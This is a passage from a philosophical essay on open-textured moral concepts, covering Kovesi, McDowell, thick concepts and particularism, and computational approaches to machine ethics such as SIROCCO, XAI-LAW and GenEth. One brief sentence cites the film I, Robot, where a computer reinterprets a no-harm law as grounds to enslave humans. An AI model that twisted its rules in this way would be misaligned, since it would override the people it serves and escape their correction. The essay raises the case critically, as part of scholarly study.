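Kovesi also thought that people need the formal element to follow a rule for using a word. Suppose someone has heard of two murders, a stabbing and a push off a cliff, and has to think of a third. She might think of a nephew who hides his aunt's insulin to inherit her house, since she won't be looking for events that resemble the first two in appearance. Wittgenstein had suggested that games are connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Football and tennis both use a ball, for example, and tennis and chess are both for two people. Kovesi objected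 that bombarding a city with cannonballs also uses balls, and that a duel is also for two people. One could connect anything to anything in this way, so people must already know which similarities matter.

Kovesi called concepts like "table" open-textured because even unmistakable tables come in endless varieties. The nephew's act is likewise an unmistakable murder, although it may not be on anyone's list. Kovesi's argument shows that people can apply a word correctly to cases that nobody has listed. Waismann used "open" in a different sense, in which a case is open only if neither a list nor the reason for having the concept settles it.

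### How a busful of conductors could invent a concept

Kovesi invented the "misticket" to show how a concept gets its point. A passenger asks a bus conductor for a fourpenny ticket, but the conductor sets his machine to five by mistake. He has to account for every ticket he prints, so he keeps this one and sells it to the next passenger who wants a fivepenny ticket. By then the ticket has expired. An inspector gets on and asks about it, and the conductor has to explain himself while people push past.

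The conductors discover that this happens to all of them, and one of them coins a word for it. If only conductors use the word, they can use it to complain. If the inspectors also accept it, a conductor can excuse himself and the passenger by saying that there is a misticket at the back of the bus. The excuse no longer depends on how well he explains himself or whether the inspector likes him. Kovesi used this example to argue that moral concepts are public from the start, because people with opposing interests had to agree on what the word would excuse.

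Anyone who knows why the word "misticket" exists can apply it to new cases. If the company brings in machines with levers, a conductor who pulls the wrong lever has made a misticket. A conductor who resells used tickets from the bin has not made one, even though his passengers also hold old tickets.

But suppose a passenger asks for a fivepenny ticket and changes his mind after the conductor has printed it. This is a misticket if the agreement was meant to prevent arguments about tickets that somebody has honestly paid for, but not if it was meant to excuse conductors for their own slips. Both descriptions of the purpose gave the same result in every case the conductors and inspectors discussed, so they may never have chosen between them.

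### Concepts with more than one point

The same thing can happen with ordinary words. The AAPAE article points out that a digital book has little in common with a paper one but is still a book, because the reason for having the concept is the same. An audiobook is a less clear case. It is a book if the concept is for talking about long works that people can keep and pass on, but perhaps not if it is for talking about things to read.

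Kovesi knew that a concept could acquire new purposes. He took an example from J. L. Austin, who supervised his work at Oxford. Before anyone manufactured levers, a lever was anything that could lift a heavy object in the right way. Once shops sold levers, a shop assistant could no longer go out to the yard and offer a customer any suitable piece of metal.

People use "injure" to decide who needs a doctor and who deserves blame or compensation. A broken arm raises all these questions at once. If somebody wipes a man's phone, no doctor can treat him, but he has a strong claim to compensation, as he would if somebody had damaged his property. It may help to ask why we distinguish injuring a person from damaging his things. If the reason is that money can replace things but not a person's abilities, then wiping the phone was probably an injury, unless he had a backup. If the reason is that an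 attack on someone's body is painful and frightening, it probably was not. This question is easier to argue about than the word itself, but two people who both understand "injure" may still answer it differently.

In an afterword to Kovesi's book, his editors R. E. Ewin and Alan Tapper apply his theory to brain death. They argue that we use heartbeat and breathing to tell whether someone has died, just as we use a uniform to recognise a police officer, but that losing these signs isn't what makes someone dead, any more than wearing the uniform makes someone a police officer. When ventilators separated these signs, people needed to ask why it matters whether a person is dead. Ewin and Tapper think that the shortage of organs is the wrong kind of reason for a new test. Surgeons could also reduce the shortage by taking organs from prisoners serving more than fifteen years, but that wouldn't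 show that the prisoners are dead.

This is a useful check on appeals to purpose because it separates the purpose of the concept of death from other things people want to achieve by redefining it, including one of the Harvard committee's aims. However, whether someone has died matters to a family deciding whether to mourn, a court dividing an estate and a doctor deciding whether to stop treatment. Before ventilators, nobody had to ask which of these purposes the concept mainly served. Ewin and Tapper themselves accept that concepts can fail to settle a case. They say that if surgeons exchanged two men's brains, our concept of a person might not determine which man was which.

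People can also ask which concept they need now instead of what a concept was for. *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (Queloz, 2025) develops this approach at length. It may be the best way to deal with an open case, but it means choosing how to use the word from now on, so it does not show that the word already applied.

### Savingdeceit and moral similarity

Kovesi used another invented word, "savingdeceit", to deal with exceptions. A maniac asks where his intended victim is, and you send him round the corner although the victim is hiding in your house. If lying is saying something false in order to deceive, you lied, and the rule that lying is wrong needs an exception. Kovesi proposed calling your act savingdeceit instead of a lie. He pointed out that we don't regard a threat to hit someone as a promise we ought to keep, because we have the separate word "threat".

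He suggested finding out what an act amounts to by asking what else the person could have done that would have amounted to the same thing. You could have bolted the door, called the police or dressed the victim as an old woman. None of these requires a false statement, so you were protecting someone, and speaking falsely was just one way to do it. This test works well for finding out what a person is trying to do, but it helps less with the phone, because whether the owner suffered an injury may not depend on what the man who wiped it was trying to do.

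The new word works much like an "unless" clause and can leave similar doubts. Suppose a doctor falsely tells a frail patient that her son survived a car crash, because he fears the truth would kill her. He deceives her to save her own life, whereas in the maniac case you deceived one person to save another, and it is not obvious whether that difference matters.

In Kovesi's hardest example, an executioner called Philippe has to execute a man called Georges. Philippe alone knows that Georges is innocent of the crime. He also knows that Georges works for the Gestapo and is about to identify the leaders of the local Resistance. Philippe has the legal right to kill him, and Kovesi asked whether doing so would still be murder. No existing word covers the whole situation, so Philippe has to reason by analogy. He might ask whether the execution would amount to the same thing as shooting Georges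 in an ambush.

The dissertation *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* objects to Kovesi's "excessive reliance on a notion of moral similarity" and concludes that his theory gives no concrete help in solving ethical problems. This is too harsh about mistickets, since a conductor can explain why pulling the wrong lever is like setting the wrong fare. It is much fairer about Philippe, because one person will compare the execution to an ambush and another to framing an innocent man, and Kovesi's theory doesn't show which comparison is better. Kovesi thought that more general concepts, such as wrongness, would guide the search, but both people already have those concepts. The dissertation also faults him for assuming that every moral dilemma has a solution, since Philippe's may not have one.

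The theory has had few followers. Tapper and Mooney, in their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on Kovesi, name three books from the theory's time that took a similar approach to ethics. One of these, Brennan's *Open-texture of Moral Concepts* (1977), applied Waismann's phrase directly to moral concepts.

### McDowell on what a kind person sees

John McDowell put less weight on purpose and more on perception. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979) he described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. If she is kind, she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and stays to help. McDowell did not think she gets this from a ranking of concerns, because no ranking drawn up in advance would be right for every situation.

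More generally, he claimed that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be codified. However carefully a person writes down her views about how to live, she will meet cases in which applying the code mechanically seems wrong to her. She needn't have changed her mind, since the code may never have captured what she thought.

McDowell expected resistance from people who assume that a person can be consistent only by following a formula. In his example, two people disagree about whether a concept applies, and when their arguments run out, one says, "You simply aren't seeing it." A critic may reply that either the speaker could in principle state a formula that would prove her right, or there is nothing to see and she is only deciding what to say.

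McDowell rejected this choice between following a formula and judging arbitrarily, using Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to continue a series by adding 2. The critic assumes that a formula is enough by itself to lead people to the right answer. But people can follow even "add 2" only because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If this dependence does not make arithmetic arbitrary, it does not make the disputed moral judgment arbitrary either.

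McDowell made a similar point about teaching. A child who hears about a few kind and unkind acts, with some talk about why they were kind or unkind, can then judge new ones. It is simpler to say that the examples changed which similarities the child notices than that the child worked out a hidden formula. McDowell thought that working out a formula would be even more surprising, since the child would have had to guess something that no adult can state.

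People who see a case differently can still argue about it by appealing to the point of the concept, as Kovesi would, or by describing the case more fully. Someone who thinks that the teacher injured the pupil might describe the pupil at twenty-five, turning down a job he wants because he would have to speak at meetings. McDowell counted such descriptions as reasons, although they do not compel agreement as a proof does.

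Like Kant's regress, his argument leaves open whether a formula exists. He relied mainly on the observation that codes keep going wrong to claim that none does. His argument also doesn't help a bystander decide whom to believe, because people on both sides of the dispute about the phone can say "You simply aren't seeing it". A snob can say the same to people who don't find their neighbours vulgar.

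McDowell's conception of virtue also makes it especially hard to codify. He held that a truly kind person never acts wrongly, so she must be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. A complete code for kindness would then have to cover rights and, by the same reasoning, everything else in morality. If "kind" just means attentive to people's feelings, a code looks less hopeless, though a kind act could then be wrong. Judging whether a case falls under the injury rule is more like this easier task, since we can tell that the woman who broke her attacker's wrist injured him without deciding whether she should have.

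### Thick concepts and the outsider

"Kind" and "cruel" both describe an act and evaluate it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick in 1985, and philosophers contrast them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which seem to describe very little. Hare and others thought that one could divide a thick concept into two parts, a description that settles what it applies to and an attitude for or against those things. In 1981 McDowell argued against this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out his argument using the word "chaste":

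1. If a description alone settled what "chaste" applies to, an outsider could learn to apply it to new cases without any grasp of why people value chastity.
2. An outsider could not do this.
3. So no description alone settles what "chaste" applies to.

Philosophers express this conclusion by saying that "chaste" has no shape at the descriptive level, meaning that the things it applies to share no distinctive feature that can be described without moral terms. The same is true of "cruel". It is cruel to read a boy's diary to his class, to keep a prisoner's letters from him, or to pretend to throw a ball for a dog until it is exhausted. Someone who didn't care about suffering or humiliation might see nothing that these acts have in common. He could memorise the examples, but he wouldn't know which other acts were cruel.

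The second premise is a plausible claim about what people can learn, but McDowell did not test it. It also needs careful wording, because Williams thought an anthropologist could learn to use "chaste" by imagining her way into the outlook behind it. She would need to understand that outlook but would not need to share it. The argument also does not refute everyone who divides thick concepts into parts. Someone can hold that "chaste" means, roughly, morally good in sexual matters, and that goodness helps to determine which acts count as chaste.

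In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that philosophers have made too much of the idea that evaluative words are shapeless. He finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. He adds that if evaluative words lack a shape in other terms, many ordinary words probably do too. For example, creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain and have nothing else relevant in common. Kovesi's example of tables supports this point, since a being that never sat down, ate or wrote might see no reason to group tables together. This makes it harder to argue that moral words are a special case, but it suggests that many words, moral or not, apply to things that nobody could pick out without understanding some human interest.

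### Whether a learnable concept must have a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), give the best-known argument that moral words must have a descriptive shape. Our moral judgments change as we learn new facts. We might judge that someone acted wrongly in breaking a promise, change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them again when we learn that many more people died as a result. We learned the word "right" from a limited number of acts, and we can apply it to new ones. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, they argue, there would be no pattern for us to learn and extend. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, traces their argument to the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are, and offers a limited defence of shapelessness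 against it.

The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that the acts a moral word applies to share no pattern at all. It is weaker against McDowell, who could say that cruel acts have their cruelty in common and that people learn to recognise it. Even if there is also a descriptive pattern, people might be able to recognise it but not state it, as with the sound of a clarinet.

The argument does not count against open texture either. To learn a word, people need a pattern that holds in the cases they learn from and in most of the new cases they meet, but not in every possible case. Children learned the word "mother" without difficulty for centuries before anyone had to ask whether it covered gestational mothers.

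Jackson, Pettit and Smith were arguing against particularism, which the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended since the 1980s. In *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases*, Nate Jackson defines it as the view that there are few or no true moral principles and that competent moral judgment does not need them. Dancy argues that the same fact can count differently in different situations. If a student has borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if she discovers that he stole it from the library. Dancy thinks that past cases provide what Nate Jackson calls a "checklist" of features that might matter in a new case, but not a rule about how much they matter.

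This is a different issue from open texture. In both situations the student clearly borrowed the book, and the question is what follows from that. A particularist could therefore think that "injure" is completely precise and still deny that injuring someone always counts against an act.

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), the generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can vary as Dancy describes but deny that this rules out principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which something is a reason. For example, it might say that borrowing something is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender had no right to it. They also hold that principles can guide people who still need good judgment to apply them.

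This reply succeeds against the view that judgment makes principles unnecessary. Applying any rule takes judgment, so the need for judgment is not by itself an objection to having rules. A principle can also help someone with excellent judgment, for example by making her ask whether her brother injured anyone when she would rather not think about it. But a principle does not replace the skill that Kovesi and McDowell were trying to explain. If the lender found the book on a train ten years ago and never tried to trace its owner, the student still has to judge whether the lender had a right to it.

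## Combining rules with past cases

A student judging whether a lender who found a book on a train had a right to it may remember how people treated similar finds, such as a wallet in a taxi or an umbrella in a café. Kant thought examples sharpen judgment, and McDowell thought a child can learn kindness from a few examples. People could therefore keep a record of past cases and consult it when they are unsure how a rule's words apply.

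Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, argue that rules and past cases must be used together. A system with rules but no experience cannot determine whether the open-textured terms in its rules match the present situation. It also needs the rules, because past cases alone are only fragments that nobody can apply to a new situation. Their paper is about machines, but theologians had combined rules with cases for centuries.

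### Casuistry and the price of a loan

Casuistry is moral reasoning by comparing particular cases. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s both had worked for an American commission on research with human subjects. The commissioners had very different religious and philosophical views, yet they usually agreed about which experiments were acceptable and disagreed mainly when they explained why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people are often surer of their verdicts on cases than of any principle behind them.

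A casuist starts from a paradigm case, one to which a rule plainly applies. She then considers cases that differ from it increasingly, and asks whether each difference matters. One of Jonsen and Toulmin's main historical examples is usury. Medieval church law forbade lenders to charge for a loan. In the paradigm case, a rich man lends money to a hungry neighbour and demands back more than he lent. But theologians accepted that a lender could claim compensation if the loan caused him a loss. They also allowed partnerships, in which an investor put money into a voyage and took a share of the profit, because he could lose his money if the ship sank.

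Merchants then combined three contracts. An investor joined a partnership, paid his partner to insure his capital, and sold the partner his uncertain share of the profit for a smaller fixed sum. Each contract was acceptable by itself, but together they gave the investor his money back plus, typically, five per cent a year, as a loan at interest would. The theologian Johann Eck defended this triple contract in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, and Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586.

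Everyone in this dispute had enough facts about the contract. It resembled the paradigm of usury because the investor took no risk, but also a partnership because the borrower was a trader hoping for profit rather than a hungry neighbour. Comparing the cases narrowed the question to whether usury is wrong because it exploits need or because the lender profits without risk. The paradigm case could not settle this because it had both features. This is the problem of relevant similarity. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a precedent helps only if people know which similarities matter.

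### How a program learns from one broken arm

Lanzarone and Gobbo distinguish two ways of getting a machine to behave ethically. In the "axiomatic" approach, the machine derives its behaviour from stated rules. In the "situated" approach, it learns good behaviour from its surroundings. They think having rules doesn't ensure that a machine will apply them sensibly. To apply Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, for example, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, a robot would have to take psychological injury into account as well as physical. But a machine that learns without rules may pick up unprincipled behaviour, and what it learns from simple tasks does not scale up to complex ones.

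To combine the approaches, they borrow explanation-based learning, a 1980s technique in which a program explains one example and then generalises the explanation. Moral rules serve as the program's background knowledge and precedents as its examples. The program needs four inputs, which for a small theory of injury could be as follows.

1. The target concept is the term to learn. Here it is injures(x, y), which means that x injures y.
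2. The domain theory is a set of general rules, in which the arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and":

   injures(x, y) ← damages(x, z), has(y, z), body_part(z)

   damages(x, z) ← breaks(x, z)

   damages(x, z) ← burns(x, z)

   body_part(z) ← arm(z)

   body_part(z) ← leg(z)

3. The training example is a past case. Ben broke Carl's arm, so the facts are breaks(Ben, item1), has(Carl, item1) and arm(item1).
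4. The operationality criterion lists the predicates that may appear in the result. Here they are "breaks", "burns", "has", "arm" and "leg".

In the first stage, the program explains why the example is an injury. Ben damaged item1 because he broke it, item1 is a body part because it is an arm, and Carl has it, so Ben injured Carl. Every branch of the explanation must end in an operational predicate. In the second stage, the program works out the general conditions under which the same explanation would hold:

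injures(x, y) ← breaks(x, z), has(y, z), arm(z)

This rule no longer mentions Ben or Carl, and anyone who can recognise arms and breakages can apply it. But it already followed from the domain theory, so the program has learned nothing new about injury. Lanzarone and Gobbo accept this, describing the standard technique as purely deductive. Its main purpose is to turn a chain of inferences into one rule that a program can reuse quickly.

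The chain of definitions stops at the operational predicates. Lanzarone and Gobbo note that researchers disagree about which predicates to treat as operational, and that the simplest method is to declare some in advance. But declaring "breaks" operational doesn't make its meaning clear. If Ben's blow left a hairline crack that only a scan could reveal, someone still has to decide whether he broke the arm.

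### Who decides how far a term reaches

The standard technique needs a complete set of rules, but open texture is a problem because nobody has one. To work without one, Lanzarone and Gobbo add a hierarchy of classes. In the injury example, arms and legs could belong to the class "body part", and phones and hearing aids to the class "device". Both classes could belong to a higher class, "support", which contains everything that a person's abilities depend on.

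The program may climb from a class to a higher one only if somebody has declared them compatible. If the programmer adds the line compatible(body_part, support), the precedent about Carl's arm yields

injures(x, y) ← breaks(x, z), has(y, z), support(z)

Without that line, the last condition is body_part(z). Suppose someone smashes the phone of the man with the failing memory instead of wiping it, so that "breaks" plainly applies. Under the rule, this person injured the man only if the line is included. The dispute is then entirely about whether to include it, and nothing in the algorithm or the facts about Carl's arm helps decide that.

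The line is also too broad. It covers the entire higher class, so breaking someone's bicycle or reading glasses becomes an injury too. The programmer could create a narrower class for things that hold a person's memories, but then she would be deciding the case of the phone herself.

Lanzarone and Gobbo's other method, analogical learning, has the same difficulty. A program matches the people and things in a known case with those in a new one and transfers the conclusion. It can also transfer relations if somebody has declared them analogous. The simplest form of the method transfers a property whenever the two cases are "sufficiently similar", and people must decide how similar is sufficient before the program runs.

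The technique still helps keep decisions consistent. A judge who broadens "injure" to cover a phone without saying so may not do the same next time, whereas a programmer has to write her decision down, so other people can find it and dispute it.

Lanzarone and Gobbo treat exceptions separately, with a default rule. In their program, an agent does wrong if he performs an action that has a bad effect, unless the program can prove that his case is exceptional. A fact added later can therefore overturn a verdict, whereas in classical logic new premises never remove a conclusion. According to the program, it is wrong to injure someone in response to a gentle invitation or an insult, but not to injure an attacker.

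Lanzarone and Gobbo describe the insult as an exception to an exception, because violence would be out of proportion to it. But deleting the line about proportion from their printed program would not change the verdict, because no line counts an insult as an acceptable motive. This mistake is easy to make when a verdict comes out as expected, and a programmer could quickly correct it.

The default rule works well for the woman who breaks her attacker's wrist. It does not help with the phone, because each case in the program begins with a fact such as performs(agent_1, injuring). Somebody has already matched the act to a term by the time the program looks for exceptions.

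### Whether ethics is computable

Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude that computer ethics does not seem finitely axiomatizable and is "therefore" un-computable in general, though part of it could be computed by adding experience to rules. Computer ethics may not be finitely axiomatizable, but it doesn't follow that it is un-computable in general.

A theory is finitely axiomatizable if all its theorems follow from some finite list of axioms. It is decidable if a program can determine, in finite time, whether any given sentence in the theory's language is a theorem. A theory can have either property without the other.

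The theory of real closed fields describes the addition, multiplication and ordering of the real numbers. For each odd degree from 3 up, it has an axiom stating that every polynomial of that degree has a root, and no finite list of axioms can replace them all. Yet the logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every sentence of the theory. For example, it replaces "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" with "b² − 4c ≥ 0", which anyone can check for given values of b and c. So a theory can be decidable without being finitely axiomatizable.

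Robinson arithmetic shows that the reverse can also happen. It has seven axioms, about zero, how to get the next number, addition and multiplication, but no program can determine for every sentence whether it follows from them.

Lanzarone and Gobbo may have meant the stronger claim that no finite set of instructions of any kind could produce the right moral verdicts. A program is a finite set of instructions, so ethics would then be uncomputable. But this premise is almost the same as the conclusion, and the difficulty of writing good axioms doesn't establish it.

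Open texture is a different obstacle from uncomputability. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the computation will eventually stop. Each computation still either stops or runs forever, so an answer exists even where no general method finds it. An open case has no answer to compute, so a more powerful computer wouldn't help.

### Linking a code of ethics to decided cases

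American engineers have a large modern collection of moral precedents. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) set up a Board of Ethical Review to give opinions on how the society's code applies to specific circumstances. According to NSPE, the board has issued more than 650 opinions.

In one opinion from 1990, tenants were suing their landlord over the state of their building. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer, who found serious structural defects that the tenants did not know about. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential, and he did. The code required engineers to protect public safety and to keep clients' information confidential. The board decided he should not have stayed silent. Readers of the opinion learn which facts made safety more important than confidentiality, which they could not learn from the code's wording.

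An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet for a term to apply, and an extensional definition lists the things the term applies to. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) considers it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define abstract moral principles intensionally in a way that lets people deduce verdicts from them. But experts often connect a principle to particular facts when they explain a decision. McLaren treats these connections as a partial extensional definition of the principle, and he built a program called SIROCCO around them.

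A user enters the facts of a new case in a restricted language. SIROCCO compares them with the facts of stored cases and suggests past opinions and parts of the code that may be relevant. McLaren tested it against a version that lacked the links between principles and facts, and against a program that searched the full text of the opinions. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than either. This is good evidence for the casuists' view that a record of which facts mattered adds information that isn't in the wording of the rules and opinions.

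However, SIROCCO predicts which rules are relevant, not whether their terms apply. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that SIROCCO avoids moral judgments and offers information to help a person decide. An engineer who discovers a slow chemical leak may learn from SIROCCO that the provision on public safety is relevant to her case, but she would still have to judge whether the leak endangers anyone.

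A newer program, ProEthica, adds a language model so it can work with ordinary prose. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes how the program finds precedents by comparing the wording of cases and the roles and duties in them, then checks the model's analysis against the code of ethics. In early tests, it found relevant precedents, and its answers fitted professional standards better than those of a language model alone. Like SIROCCO, it is meant to assist professionals, not replace their judgment.

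### Listing the readings and arguing for one

A program can also show a user that a term has several possible readings. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) does this for parts of the Italian criminal code. It uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which one program can produce several consistent collections of conclusions, called answer sets.

Italian law distinguishes snatching an object from robbery, which involves violence or threats against the victim. The distinction depends partly on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. Dovier and colleagues therefore list several levels of adherence, and the program produces one answer set for each. If a photograph shows the gap between a woman's handbag and her waist, the user can add a line that rules out some of the levels. A judge can reasonably accept a conclusion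 that appears in every remaining answer set, but one that appears in only a few needs more thought.

This works well when people know the possible readings in advance. A list of levels of adherence suits a vague term because people know beforehand that the doubtful cases will lie somewhere between a loose reading and a tight one. But suppose a thief pulls away a woman's insulin pump, which delivers the drug through a tube under her skin. People may doubt whether he snatched something she was carrying or attacked part of her body, and no level of adherence expresses that doubt. Someone would have to think of the new reading before adding it to the list.

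Precedents can also conflict. Whether harm counts as personal injury in Italian law depends on whether the victim suffered an illness. Italy's highest criminal court treated neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a court in Bari held in 2022 that it was only pain. One maxim gives priority to later rulings and another to higher courts, so they support opposite outcomes. Dovier and colleagues had the program report a contradiction, which is more honest than having it silently choose one ruling, but the judge still has to decide between them.

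The computer scientist John Licato, in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021), proposes a way of making such choices. He argues that a machine should act on the interpretation with the best support from "minimally defeasible" interpretive arguments, which are roughly those that objections have the least chance of defeating. An interpretive argument gives a reason for reading a term in a certain way, such as its ordinary meaning, a precedent or the purpose of the rule. (Licato and colleagues have also collected survey data on how people interpret rules.)

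In the case of the wiped phone, one person might argue that "injure" ordinarily means harming someone's body, and nobody touched this man. Another might reply that English courts count psychiatric illness as bodily harm even when nobody touched the victim. The first could answer that such an illness is still inside the victim, whereas the phone was on a table. Each reply makes the disagreement more precise, and the exchange may expose bad arguments, but neither side is guaranteed to win. Deciding whether an objection defeats an argument also takes judgment, so Licato's proposal gives people a better procedure for interpreting rules but doesn't remove the need for judgment that Kant identified.

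### Too many rules fit the same cases

A critic may object that past cases can't determine a new one, because any finite set of cases fits many general rules. One can calculate how many. Suppose people describe every case by k yes-or-no features, such as whether someone touched the victim and whether the effect lasted. There are 2ᵏ possible descriptions, and a rule about injury has to answer yes or no for each. If people have already settled n of these descriptions, the number of rules that fit all the settled ones is

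2^(2ᵏ − n)

Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible descriptions. If ten of these are settled, 2²², or 4,194,304, possible rules agree with the precedents. For any unsettled description, exactly half of these rules count it as an injury, so the precedents alone give no reason to classify it either way.

Most of the four million rules are as strange as "quinjure", and nobody would consider them. The objection matters because some sensible rules also disagree. Consider two:

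- An act injures someone if it damages his body or brain.
- An act injures someone if it takes away an ability he needs to look after himself.

Under both rules, a broken spine and a disabling psychiatric illness are injuries, and a stolen umbrella is not. The rules differ on the wiped phone. More cases like the broken spine would not help anyone choose between the rules, because both classify such cases the same way.

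One might try to measure how similar cases are. In *Australia II*, the philosopher Martin Peterson discusses the winged keel of the yacht that won the America's Cup in 1983. Its official designer was an Australian, but the Dutch engineer Peter van Oossanen says that he designed it himself. Peterson finds that the American and Dutch engineering codes conflict on this case, and he resolves the conflict by extending reasoning from similar cases to cases that are not fully similar. In his wider work he treats similarity as a distance, so a principle applies to a case that is closer to its paradigm case than to any other principle's. This makes comparisons explicit, but the distances depend on which features people measure and how they weight them. For example, the phone is close to an arm if one measures what its owner can do without it, but far away if one measures what it is made of.

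Machine learning has the same problem, as an example from Anderson and Anderson (2015), *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, illustrates. Their program, GenEth, derives a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. In the example, the principle determines when a car should take control from its driver. It should take over if the driver keeps drifting out of his lane for no reason, for instance, but not if he is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. Each case receives scores for features such as staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing harm. GenEth derived a principle from six cases that gives the right answer in all of them.

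The principle fails on an easy seventh case. One of its clauses makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane, too late to miss a pedestrian, or swerve into a clear lane and miss him. The principle then makes each action preferable to the other. None of the six cases had set lane-keeping against someone's safety, so the program never had to rank the two.

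Anderson and Anderson reasonably reply that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover everything and that more cases would refine it. If ethicists added the pedestrian case, the program would have to narrow the clause about lanes. GenEth can also detect when its list of features is too short. If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, they must have overlooked a difference, and the program prompts them to add it. This is an advantage over an informal collection of precedents, where such a conflict might go unnoticed for years. GenEth still depends on someone thinking of cases like the pedestrian's before a car encounters them.

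Another reply is that nobody learns from cases alone. People bring beliefs about what matters, and these rule out nearly all of the four million rules. Explanation-based learning relies on such beliefs from the start. Experiments by Dovier and colleagues, using a program that learns rules from coded court judgments, show how much difference such beliefs make. For the crimes of beating and personal injury, the program finished in about a quarter of a second when the researchers wrote out 21 candidate rules for it. When they supplied only a vocabulary and let the program construct the candidates, it had 93,996 to consider and took about nine minutes. For some other crimes, constructing the candidates this way would have exhausted the computer's memory.

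The reply explains how learning from cases is possible, but on that explanation much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the 21 rules. One rule that the program learned, from a judgment about a slap, is that anyone who slaps another person does him damage. This rule would also cover someone who slaps a friend's neck to kill a mosquito. The court presumably meant a hostile slap, but the rule's only conditions are that there was a slap and that two different people were involved.

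The best reply to the critic is that sensible rules often agree about a new case even though they disagree elsewhere. Both rules about injury, for example, imply that a blow that blinds someone injures him. A person can therefore check whether every reasonable way of generalising the past cases gives the same answer about the new one. If so, the precedents settle it. If not, as with the phone, the precedents leave it open, and she can look for a reason to prefer one generalisation, such as the purpose of the concept. Casuists who recorded their reasons left their successors more guidance than those who recorded only their verdicts.

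### Learning moral meanings from people

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan raises a different worry, about where a machine's understanding of moral words comes from. He thinks current approaches face a trilemma, because each of the three ways to give a machine this understanding has problems.

Programmers can give each word a strict definition. Arvan imagines a machine that is forbidden to physically damage any human being who is not damaging someone else. He thinks any strict definition will produce mechanical behaviour that most people would reject. For example, a surgical robot under this rule could not make an incision, but it could erase the data on someone's phone.

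If programmers instead let the machine choose among interpretations, it faces the disagreements among ethicists, who have read Kant's principle of respect for humanity in many ways. It may also find a loophole, as in the film *I, Robot*, where a computer reinterprets a law against harming humans as a reason to enslave them for their own protection.

The remaining option is to let machines learn the meanings of open-textured terms from human behaviour. Arvan argues that they would then copy people's moral failures, including theft and murder, and that the machines' superior abilities might magnify those failures.

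This last worry is weaker for systems that learn from considered verdicts. People tell many lies that they would condemn if asked, but a program like GenEth learns from what ethicists agree is right rather than from how people behave. Considered verdicts can still be wrong, however. Some casuists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries held that a gentleman could kill a man to avoid the dishonour of a slap. A program trained on their opinions would have learned this along with their more sensible views.

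The worry is also weaker for matching cases to terms than for moral verdicts. A community can be mistaken about whether duelling is wrong, but it has much more authority over what its own word "injure" covers. Thick concepts such as "cruel" are an intermediate case. Many slaveholders refused to call a whipping cruel, and a machine that learned the word from them would have learned to overlook slaves' suffering.

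Strict definitions are less of a problem when people can revise them. The compatibility lines in Lanzarone and Gobbo's method are strict, but a programmer who sees that they classify every broken bicycle as an injury can remove one of the lines. Strictness becomes a serious problem if a machine has to act before anyone notices such an error.

Arvan's own solution is for machines to copy how he thinks people cope. People imagine different pasts and futures and negotiate how to interpret a principle, renegotiating when necessary. He sets this out in six steps, and argues that machines with more processing power could do it more reliably than people, by people's own standards. Kovesi's conductors and inspectors arrived at the word "misticket" in a similar way. Negotiation of this kind can give an open term a meaning that people are willing to live with, especially if each side needs the other's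 agreement. It is less clear why the result would be fair to someone in a weak bargaining position, such as a man who can't remember what was on his phone.

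## Whether unsettled cases have right answers, and how to act in them

When people negotiate over whether wiping a man's phone injured him, they may be giving "injure" a meaning it lacked, or arguing about something that was already true or false. Some philosophers think no case is open in Waismann's sense. In their view, the question about the phone has an answer, and people hesitate only because they don't know it.

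### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defended the boldest view of this kind, epistemicism, in *Vagueness* (1994). Epistemicists think that even a word like "heap" has an exact boundary. On this view, there is a smallest number of grains that can make a heap, but nobody can find out what it is.

This is hard to believe, but a short argument supports something very close to it. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) applies the argument to moral terms, using an example from Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park and wants to look at something else.

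1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. Suppose that, for every whole number n, if he may look away for n seconds, he may look away for n + 1 seconds.
4. Then, starting from 1 and applying 3 again and again, he may look away for 300 seconds, which contradicts 2.
5. So 3 is false, and for some number n he may look away for n seconds but not for n + 1.

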